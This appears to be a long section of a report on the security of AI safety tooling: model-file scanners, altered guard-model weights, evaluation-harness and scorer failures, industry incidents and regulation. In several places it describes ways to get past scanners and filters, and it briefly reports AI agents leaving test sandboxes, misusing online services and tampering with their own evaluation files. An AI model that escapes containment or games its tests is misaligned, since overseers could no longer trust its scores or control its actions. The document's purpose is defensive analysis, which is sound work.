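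Most model scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them. A scanner with a *denylist* flags functions known to be dangerous, so it misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list. A scanner with an *allowlist* flags anything it does not recognise as safe, including code in many harmless models. Either kind can go wrong because the same function may rebuild part of a model in one file and be used to attack the user in another. Hugging Face likewise says in *Third-party scanner*, its page on JFrog, that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

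ModelShield opens a model, runs it on made-up inputs and monitors what it does to the computer, such as reading a password file and then sending data over the internet. This takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. The method doesn't rely on guesses about what an instruction is for, but it can't detect malicious code that does nothing harmful during the test.

### How often the scanners are wrong

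Ali and Case compared five scanners on PickleBall's dataset of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. They also checked how many of the 41 malicious models from Hugging Face each scanner would have caught.

| Scanner | Malicious files missed, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 | Malicious models caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | 12 |
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 | 38 |
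| Fickling | 82 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 | 41 |

The last column favours ModelShield because the 41 models it covers are the ones ModelShield found. The first column puts ModelShield at a disadvantage, because 23 of the 37 files it missed did nothing harmful when run, and 16 of those only printed a message. Whether a scanner should flag such files depends on whether it is meant to detect harmful code or any code that doesn't belong in a model.

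PickleScan caught 94 percent of the malicious files in the older collection but only 56 percent of the recent models. Many of the recent ones used functions not on its blocklist or came in packaging it could not open. The higher figure would be a poor guide to how well PickleScan protects users today. Fickling did badly on the older files because it could not read PyTorch's usual packaging.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice, because so few models are malicious. Ali and Case ran the other four scanners on 10,000 models from their search. Together they flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed that eight were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every malicious model. ModelShield caught five of the eight. If it missed the same share across the whole search, the true number of malicious models would be about 66 rather than 41, though eight cases are too few for a firm estimate.

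Qin and colleagues found a similar problem in the labels on Hugging Face. Of 8,859 popular pickle files with a scan result, the site marked 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 as unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found no malicious behaviour. Most were YOLO models that used an ordinary Python function which attackers also use. People who regularly see such warnings on harmless models will probably learn to ignore them.

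PickleScan wrongly flagged about 25 percent of the harmless models in Qin and colleagues' test, compared with 6 percent in Ali and Case's. The choice of models explains a little of the gap, because Qin and colleagues included the 21 models that Hugging Face had already mislabelled. Without those models, PickleScan's rate was still about 23 percent.

The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to judge what each suspicious function does in context. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers assembled that collection themselves, so an outside test would be more convincing. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 models, eight of them malicious, would produce about 70 false alarms, or about nine for each malicious model.

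### Harmful files that pass as clean

Some misses come from flaws in the scanners themselves. In September 2025, the security company Trail of Bits uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the site's scanners did not detect it. The test is simple and the result is clear, although Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) uses it to promote the company's own scanner. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* also cites critical flaws that researchers found in PickleScan.

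A common cause of scanner failures is that the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. The loader may unpack a compressed file that the scanner can't open, or it may tolerate an error that makes the scanner stop early. Qin and colleagues tried seven published examples of this kind, and PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling could not scan any of them. In another test, ModelScan finished its scan of two malicious files and reported no problem.

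A scanner that can't read a file should report that clearly, and the user's software should then refuse to load the file. This does not always happen. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners on files that exploited flaws in Keras and skops, two other tools for saving and loading models. PickleScan classified every file as "not a pickle", including one that contained a malicious pickle. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a file with neither a good nor a bad badge may be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error. A hurried user could easily take the missing badge to mean that the scanners found no problem. Qin and colleagues found no valid result for 685 of the pickle files they identified.

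DITTO avoids the mismatch by using the machine-learning software's own loader to find the instructions and intercepting them before anything dangerous runs. Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any scanner gives, which limits the damage when one scanner misses a malicious file. In the Keras tests, the site marked one malicious file as unsafe even though only Protect AI had detected it. The same rule also passes on every scanner's false alarms, and JFrog labelled some harmless Keras models unsafe.

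Hugging Face says that its pickle scan "is not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user. It also advises companies not to use pickle files in production and to use safetensors instead. For a company that only needs the weights, safetensors is more reliable than any of the scanners, because the files contain no instructions for a scanner to misjudge.

### Altered weights in a guard model

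All of these tools, including ModelShield, look for harmful code, so they would not detect changes to a guard model's weights that made it approve messages it should block. The altered file would contain numbers and labels like the original, and would load normally without touching anything else on the computer.

People already openly change models' weights to remove safety behaviour. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Somebody sabotaging a guard model would leave the tag off. The malicious models that Ali and Case, Düzgün, and JFrog describe attacked users' computers or coding agents, and none is known to have been a sabotaged guard model.

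Research offers no file check that would establish whether a model is safe. Cesarano and Monperrus write that the behaviour of trained weights "cannot be inferred from inspection alone", unlike that of a script or chat template, which a reviewer can read. A publisher's signature, which Meiklejohn and colleagues recommend, would reveal only changes made after signing.

The user therefore has to test what the model does, and a narrow change is hard to find this way. Suppose the altered guard model approves one harmful message in 1,000 that the original would have blocked. A test with 500 randomly chosen harmful messages has only a 39 percent chance of including any such message. If the original missed 5 percent of harmful messages, the tester would expect about 25 misses anyway and would have no reason to notice one more. Running the original and the suspect copy on the same messages would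 make a difference easier to see, if the tester has an original to trust and the messages include the kind that the change affects.

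## Evaluation tools and the integrity of their results

Anyone who tests a model has to trust the evaluation harness that runs the test. If the harness wrongly reports that a model refused 99 percent of harmful requests, the developer may release a model it would otherwise have held back. No published account of the attacks described so far mentions a changed test score. But ordinary bugs have produced many wrong scores, and some probably went uncorrected for more than a year.

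### What a harness has to get right

A safety score is meaningful only if the harness gave the intended questions to the intended model, kept the test isolated, scored the answers correctly and reported the result unchanged. The harness and its dependencies handle all these steps, so malicious code in any of this software could produce a believable but wrong score.

| What has to be right | What malicious code could cause |
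|---|---|
| The test set | The model gets easier or fewer questions than the report claims |
| The model | A more cautious model answers in place of the one named |
| The environment | The answers leak into the test, or the model reaches real systems |
| The scorer | Harmful answers count as safe |
| The report | The published score differs from the one the scorer produced |

Bugs have already caused some of these problems. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used to supply a dummy question if the test set was empty. According to a copy of the changelog kept by Safety CLI, its developers changed it in early 2025 to stop with an error instead. *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness* (Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2026) lists similar repairs in version 0.4.12 of EleutherAI's harness. Earlier code left the question out of RACE, a reading test, and damaged answers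 containing brackets in GPQA, a science test.

A harness can also lose part of a question or answer. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that when a prompt is too long for the model, EleutherAI's harness cuts off the beginning and records the result as complete. EleutherAI says version 0.4.0 of the harness sometimes stopped the model's answers too early. In a safety test, this could leave out the harmful part of an answer.

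The harness does not always contact the model directly. Version 0.4.12, released seven weeks after the March attack on the LiteLLM gateway, lets testers use LiteLLM to reach more than 100 model providers. If a compromised gateway sent the questions to a more cautious model, the harness would receive normal-looking answers and calculate a better safety score.

Isolation has to prevent test material from leaking to the model and prevent the model from acting outside the test. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes how leaks can occur through the model's training data, searches during the test, or the harness's prompts. SecurityBrief UK reports that in a 2026 AISI hacking test, AI agents tried to contact real people, and one misused GitHub and other online services. Security monitoring caught the activity. AISI accepted that its design choices had partly enabled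 it, according to CyberScoop. Malicious code in the isolation software could cause a similar loss of control, and could hide it if the monitoring depended on the same software. Models can also tamper with their own tests, and in *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) scripted tampering succeeded every time the evaluation files were editable.

Even the final arithmetic can be wrong. Before version 0.4.12, EleutherAI's function for calculating a median could return an arbitrary value from the list.

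### Giskard's exposure to the LiteLLM attack

Giskard makes tools that test AI models and agents, and some of its services used LiteLLM. The day after the malicious releases of March 2026, *LiteLLM supply chain compromise* (Dora and Berenstein, 2026) explained who might be affected.

Giskard's commercial customers were safe because the company had pinned LiteLLM to a clean version on the systems it ran. The pin did not protect its open-source users. Three Giskard packages could install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, so anyone who installed or updated them during the attack might have received the malware. Giskard gave users a script that searched for traces of the malware.

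Other testing tools also depended on LiteLLM. Comet listed its own evaluation tool, Opik, among the packages that depended on it directly.

Dora and Berenstein wrote that the same attack would not have worked on Giskard's releases, because Giskard already used Trusted Publishing, pinned its dependencies by hash and separated the steps of its release pipeline. But they admitted that they could not easily guarantee that no other credential would have leaked. Their caution was justified, as LiteLLM had also adopted Trusted Publishing and separate environments by October, and an attacker still got a malicious version through its pipeline.

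Giskard planned to confirm over the following days that all its projects followed these practices. It also planned to add a tool that finds mistakes in release workflows, wait before installing new versions of dependencies, limit which secrets each step could read, and review the risks of its third-party software.

These measures protect credentials and releases. Dora and Berenstein do not mention checking test results. The malware was built to steal, but its backdoor could also have altered scores. After rebuilding an infected test machine, a team would therefore have been wise to repeat any test that a release decision depended on.

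### The security record of three harnesses

A few harnesses support a large share of published testing. According to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, hundreds of papers and dozens of organisations, including NVIDIA and Cohere, have used EleutherAI's harness. AISI uses Inspect for many of its tests of the most advanced models. AISI says it has also helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two independent evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the same isolation tools.

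*lm-eval*, a page in the automated directory DepScope, rates version 0.4.12 of EleutherAI's harness "safe to use" and lists no known vulnerabilities. The release notes for the same version list about a dozen fixes to individual tests. Both can be accurate, because vulnerability databases record flaws that an attacker could exploit, and a bug that miscounts answers usually isn't one. The release notes don't identify which published scores the bugs affected, so a company would have to work out for itself whether an old result was still sound.

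A clean record may also mean that few people have looked for flaws or known where to report them. Around September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed no security policy for EleutherAI's harness or for Inspect. Either project may have added one since, and the listing could miss a policy that covers a whole organisation.

Inspect had 93 releases between 3 January and 26 September 2026, or about one every three days, according to its package page, AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The page lists 41 direct dependencies, none of them fixed to an exact version. Thirty-one have a minimum version, one of which also has a maximum, and ten have no limit. Inspect's developers can use a file that records exact versions, but someone who installs the package in the ordinary way gets the newest compatible versions. Loose limits are normal for a library, since exact ones would often clash with a user's other software.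 But they mean that two laboratories using the same release of Inspect could be running different versions of its dependencies.

Many people contribute the tests. Inspect offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations from a collection that Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* describes as contributed by the community. Some test sets for EleutherAI's harness come with their own code, as some models do. In August 2025 the project temporarily kept a dependency at an older version so that it could still support test sets with their own code (EleutherAI, 2025).

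Promptfoo is the most explicit about what its users have to trust. Its *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* warns that the open-source tool runs with the user's permissions and does not sandbox the code users configure. It tells them to run datasets, models and settings from untrusted sources only in isolation, with access to as few secrets as possible.

In February 2026, Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting promptfoo package* recorded a medium-severity flaw in versions before 0.119.11. A setting meant to keep the tested system's answers out of one part of Promptfoo did not always work, so private text could leak. A copy of Promptfoo's *Security Policy* says that the project does not add security fixes to old releases. Testers often keep an old version to compare scores from year to year, and that version would not receive fixes.

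Researchers have found more serious flaws in related tools:

- Security Point Break (2026) reports a flaw rated 9.9 out of 10 in the 0DIN AI Scanner, a model-testing tool from Mozilla's AI security team. It let any logged-in user run code inside the application, and version 1.4.1 fixed it.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31228* (2026) describes a flaw in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox that could give an attacker full control of a machine testing how well a model resists attack.
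- Aikido (2025) found a flaw in pydantic-evals, another testing library, that also let attackers run code. Version 1.0.1 fixed it.

An attacker with that much access to a testing tool might be able to change its scores as well as steal its keys.

### What audits of scorers have found

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) studied problems reported in evaluation harnesses. Among reports of algorithmic errors, 43.3 percent concerned the scoring of individual answers. In one case, the code for BBQ, a test of social bias, contained a fixed list of answers that meant "unknown". When somebody ran it on a version of the test with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without giving an error. Only 22.8 percent of the harnesses could estimate the uncertainty in a score, so most gave users no help in judging whether a small difference between scores was real.

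Safety scores are particularly hard to calculate because a person or program has to decide whether an answer is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) gave the same 1,040 answers to eight automated scorers. The answers came from two Llama models under an automated attack, and human reviewers judged that 48 of the attacks had succeeded. The last column below is calculated from the error counts.

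| Scorer | Successful attacks missed, of 48 | Failed attacks counted as successes | Resulting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | – | – | 4.6% |
| Matching of set phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 successful attacks, but its false alarms made up for its misses, so its total was just one percentage point above the human figure. A developer who checked only the total could easily conclude that the tool worked.

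Changing the threshold also had a large effect. One scorer rated each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6 percent when a rating of 3 or more counted as a success, but 1.3 percent when only a 5 counted. Changing one number in a settings file would therefore make the models look more than three times as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language models acting as safety judges with human labels on 6,442 samples. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. The best scorer in *What Counts as Attack Success?* did much better, with agreement with human reviewers of 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The samples may explain some of the gap, because all eight scorers in that study rejected 918 of the 1,040 answers and they disagreed about only 112.

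A scorer can also be accurate overall and still distort a comparison. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used six prompts to ask six models about things that do not exist. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the automatic scorer scored 0.916 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. But its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6 percent with one prompt to 33.3 percent with another, so an apparent difference between two prompts could come from the scorer. The reference labels came from language models, so they could also be wrong.

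Some scorers barely check an answer's content. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined nine tests of AI agents and found one that scored only the form of the answer. Another used a language model as judge without giving it a correct answer to compare against, so a confident but made-up answer could pass.

A flawed benchmark can produce wrong scores for a long time. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 tasks. Its creators later confirmed them. Some defects made tasks impossible, and others caused correct solutions to be rejected. The benchmark became public in October 2024, about 18 months before the audit appeared.

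Auditors make the same kinds of mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes an audit of whether small edits to test questions changed models' scores. For BBQ and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods), the edits appeared in one copy of the questions but not in the copy the scorer used, so the auditors were comparing each question with itself. A check of the first copy had suggested that fewer than 2 percent of the edits failed, when all of them did.

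### Whether replication would expose a tampered harness

Repeating a safety test may not reveal that a supply-chain attack has altered the harness, because everyone who installs the malicious release gets the same altered code. If the attacker had changed only one developer's copy, the tampering would probably be found quickly, since safety scores are often public and other laboratories that repeated the tests would get different results.

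Suppose a model complies with 8 percent of harmful requests, and a tampered scorer misses half of these cases. A laboratory that tests 1,000 requests will report about 4 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If ten laboratories each test a different 1,000 requests with the same scorer and pool their results, they will still get about 4 percent, but the margin of error will shrink to about 0.4 points, making the wrong figure look more certain.

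Unintentional errors survive in the same way. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found the same mistakes in the code that produced a test's reference answers and the code that replayed the task to check them, so rerunning the check could not reveal the mistakes.

In the example above, a laboratory that used a different harness would get about 8 percent. It would then have to decide whether the 4-point gap meant that something was wrong, though harnesses that nobody has tampered with often differ by that much. *dQwen3.5* (2026) compared scores from a rewritten harness with other developers' published scores for the same models. The median difference over 18 results was about two points, but two results differed by roughly 13 because the answers were generated or processed differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its scores with those from Stanford's HELM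 harness, and on four benchmarks even the ranking of the three models they had in common changed.

Tests with the same name may not measure the same thing. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compared how three harnesses score multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, HELM joins each answer to the question before ranking them, and Inspect compares the letters A to D. An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on a programming test with one set of tools and 55.4 percent with another. A laboratory that noticed a discrepancy caused by tampering could easily attribute it to differences like these.

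Scoring the same saved answers with a second, separately written scorer tests the scoring more precisely than repeating the whole evaluation, because the questions, the model and its settings stay the same and any difference must come from the scoring. The harness in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of eight cybersecurity tests, makes this possible by saving each raw answer along with the result it extracted. A compromised harness could also alter the saved answers, so the second laboratory would ideally get them from somewhere the harness cannot write to, such as the model provider's logs.

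## What AI companies and their customers do to check their safety tools

The largest AI developers depend on the same open-source code as everybody else, and in spring 2026 both OpenAI and Mistral AI reported supply-chain incidents. These developers publish a fair amount about how they protect their software, but most of it covers model weights or software in general, and only a little covers the tools that filter and test models. Customers can't inspect a provider's filters, so they have to rely partly on their own tests.

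### Anthropic's controls for model weights

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. They included filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological or chemical weapons, and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic said the controls focused on protecting model weights from theft. In the accompanying report, Anthropic treats the filters as a separate kind of safeguard, which protects the public from misuse.

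An appendix to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes ten of the controls. The company requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights and "other sensitive resources". Employees' devices run only software the company has approved, a control known as *binary allowlisting*. A central system collects logs and searches them for unusual activity.

These controls probably make it harder to tamper with a filter too, but the appendix does not list filters or evaluation harnesses among the things they protect. Approving someone's access to the weights is also different from reviewing a change to a filter. Binary allowlisting can block an unknown program, but an approved program such as Python may still load a malicious library. Central logs are harder for an intruder to erase than logs on a single machine, but the appendix doesn't say whether they are *tamper-evident*,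 meaning that any later change would show.

Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks among the threats it plans for. It does not claim that ASL-3 security can stop governments with advanced hacking skills, or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. The controls might therefore not stop an employee who behaved like Jia Tan.

An earlier edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous models, called more broadly for keeping compromised components out of the systems and software used to develop models, with a software inventory and file integrity checks. By February 2026 Anthropic had dropped some of its specific lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid.

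The February report also lists Anthropic's models and what the company knows about their alignment, including whether they might have dangerous unintended goals. It marks the small models that detect and prevent misuse as "Not evaluated". Anthropic believes that many models with such limited abilities pose little risk whatever their goals. That is a reasonable view of the models' own behaviour, but it doesn't address what happens if somebody alters one or switches it off.

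### The filter that was off for eleven months

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. No attacker caused the failure. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed the failure, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes it in detail.

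A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. Reviewers therefore had no log entries that might have revealed the problem, and Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered information with both harmless and harmful uses.

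This is fairly good evidence that nobody did serious damage, but it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts, since staff read only 92. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February report, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

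The same platforms had a second problem. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block biological content. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### What Anthropic now checks in its tests

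Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) goes further than the company's earlier statements by explicitly covering evaluation environments. Anthropic published it on 31 August, a month after disclosing three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no internet access.

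Anthropic's first incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the search found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models had reached the open internet.

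Anthropic admits that it had relied mainly on the test environment being configured correctly and usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. When outside organisations test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, Anthropic now asks them to check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended connection and to keep the keys to the model outside it. It also asks them to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and to run a monitor that can stop the test if the model goes beyond its permitted targets. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself.

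The practices should make it harder for a mistake or a compromised sandbox to go unnoticed. They cover what the model can reach during a test, but not whether the scorer counts the model's answers correctly or whether the harness has a malicious dependency.

Anthropic has looked more closely at scoring in its training environments, which set a model tasks and reward it for the results. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments it was using for faults including broken tasks and rewards a model could earn by cheating. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms.

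### OpenAI's two incidents

On 31 March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library for sending web requests. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated workflow downloaded and ran one of them. The workflow had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications, including ChatGPT. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like genuine OpenAI software.

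OpenAI names two mistakes in the workflow. The workflow identified one of its automated steps by tag instead of pinning it to a hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a version that had just come out. CPO Magazine reports that the malicious versions were available for three hours, so a one-day wait would have kept them out.

OpenAI thinks the malware probably failed to steal the certificate because of the order in which the workflow ran. The company replaced the certificate anyway and checked that nobody had altered its published software. It gave Mac users until 8 May to update their applications.

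Three days after that deadline, the Mini Shai-Hulud worm spread through TanStack's packages and infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers stole a limited set of credentials from source code repositories that the two employees could access. The repositories contained signing certificates for the company's applications, so OpenAI again had to replace its certificates and ask Mac users to update, this time by 12 June.

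After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started installing the missing protections across the company, including a minimum age for packages and software to check where new packages came from. The two devices had not yet received these settings, which OpenAI says would have blocked the malicious download. The minimum age would have mattered more than the provenance check, because TanStack's malicious packages had valid provenance.

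Both statements say that OpenAI found no unauthorised changes to its published software. Neither mentions its moderation service, the tests it runs on its models or Promptfoo, the testing tool OpenAI had agreed to buy in March. The statements may well cover these too, but a customer who relies on the moderation service can't tell from them whether anyone checked that service specifically.

### Mistral AI's advisory

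Mistral AI found that the worm had reached a developer's device but had not affected the company's main infrastructure. It removed the malicious packages and published its advisory on 12 May, then closed the investigation two days later. The malicious npm versions were harmless because they tried to run a file that did not exist. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44735* (2026) lists them as available from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning. The malicious Python version worked and was available for roughly three hours.

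The advisory usefully tells customers to look for the bad versions in stored copies as well as in running systems. A company that keeps packages in a private registry or a Docker image could install the malware from there weeks after Mistral AI removed it from PyPI. The advisory doesn't explain how the attackers got permission to publish the Python version, or what Mistral AI has changed to prevent another such release.

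LiteLLM's gateway can send requests to Mistral AI's models, but LiteLLM was not exposed because it contacts those models directly over the web and does not install Mistral AI's library. A safety tool with fewer dependencies has fewer ways to receive malicious code, though its developers have to write and maintain more code themselves.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have published

Google has for years used an internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, to control which programs may run in its data centres. It checks that engineers have reviewed a program's code and that an approved system built it. SLSA grew out of this work. A filter that runs in those data centres would presumably have to pass the same checks, but Google presents the system as protection for its software and users' data in general. The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework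 bases its security levels on the risk that someone will steal model weights.

Microsoft developed the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework, a guide to using open-source packages safely, and gave it to OpenSSF in 2022. The guide covers keeping an inventory of packages, scanning them and, at the most demanding level, rebuilding them from source. It applies to any software, not only safety tools. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure content filter describes what happens in an outage but not how Microsoft would detect tampering.

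In its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models against hacking and theft. It also releases safety tools for others to use, such as the guard model Llama Guard. For users of those tools, how Meta builds and signs them matters at least as much as how it protects its unreleased weights.

| Company | Controls or incidents it has described | What the statements cover |
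|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approval by two people, approved programs only, central logs | Model weights |
| Anthropic | Sandbox checks and live monitoring | Evaluation environments, by name |
| OpenAI | Minimum package age, provenance checks, replacement of certificates | Software in general |
| Google and Google DeepMind | Code review and build checks before a program runs, protection against theft | Software in general and model weights |
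| Microsoft | Inventory, scanning and rebuilding of packages | Software in general |
| Meta | Protection against hacking and theft | Its most dangerous models |
| Mistral AI | Investigation of malicious releases | Its own software libraries |

The table covers only public statements, so companies may do more than it shows. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full list of a filter's dependencies would help an attacker. But a company could say that it tests its filters every hour on every route without revealing the test messages.

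### What outside reviewers could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' own misbehaviour was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

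The reviewers also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not inspect the monitoring system, so they could judge only Anthropic's description of it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

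Anthropic has since offered more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting company. It says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

Greater access has not always meant that the public sees more. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers. METR describes the important redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement on those points.

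Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Assessments like this one examine what a model might do. An audit of a filter would also have to check who can change it, which outside code it runs and whether it blocks what it should on every route.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the August report. According to The Next Web, the model's review criticised one section as too reassuring and noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Some evaluations had leaked into the training data, which can inflate later scores. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism, but the review was not independent. As of August, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside audit of the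 risk reports but had not done so.

### What the law requires

The EU has the most specific rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must protect against cyberattacks on the models and the physical equipment that runs them.

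The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it in 2025. Meta declined but still has to comply with the Act. The code's security measures focus on unauthorised access to models and the theft of unreleased weights. Signatories also agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of learning of it.

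The code comes closer to covering safety tools in its rules for evaluations, which should be valid and reproducible. Rerunning a compromised harness would only repeat its error, so checking some answers with a separately written scorer would be better evidence of validity.

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers products with digital elements, including most commercial software that customers install. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the fuller notification for an incident. The Act's main security requirements, including a software bill of materials, apply from 11 December 2027.

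An incident counts as severe if it could put malicious code into a product. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 seems to qualify, provided that the company that makes LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer selling a product in the EU. Volunteers who publish open-source software without a commercial purpose are largely exempt. The Act would probably not have required a report about Anthropic's missing filters, because nobody had attacked them and the models ran as an online service. A safety tool can therefore stop working for months without the Act requiring a report.

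When a supplier has an incident, its customers have to decide what evidence to keep. Sharma, in *The OpenAI TanStack incident*, raises this question for organisations that use AI under the EU's AI Act, and warns that a supplier's public statement has limits. OpenAI can describe its own systems but can't show what a particular customer's filter did on 11 May, so the customer would need its own record of the version it was running and the results of its tests that day.

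The US relies mostly on guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the Secure Software Development Framework and added a supplement for AI models in 2024. The framework recommends protecting code from tampering and keeping provenance records, but private companies don't have to follow it. Federal agencies used to have to get software suppliers to declare, on a standard form, that they followed certain secure practices. The White House budget office withdrew that rule in January 2026 and left agencies to set requirements according to risk. Anthropic mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

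The UK has two voluntary codes from 2025, one on the cybersecurity of AI and one on software in general. Under the AI code, organisations should secure their supply chains, test their systems and monitor how they behave. Under the software code, suppliers should protect the systems they use to build their products. Together the codes cover much of what a careful guardrail developer should do, but neither carries a penalty for developers that ignore it.

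### Pinning and isolation

A company that installs its own safety tools can start by pinning them by hash. Its configuration lists the expected hash of every package, including transitive dependencies, and the installer stops if a downloaded file does not match. The company should also pin the tools in its release pipeline, since attackers got into LiteLLM in March through an unpinned scanner.

Pinning one step may not pin everything the step downloads. OpenAI's workflow needed both a hash for the automated step and a minimum age for the packages it installed.

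Isolation limits the damage if a malicious version is installed anyway. A scanner needs to read code but doesn't need publishing keys, and an evaluation harness rarely needs access to customers' data. Each can run in its own environment with a short list of permitted connections. Anthropic now blocks all outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, which would make it harder for malware to send out stolen credentials.

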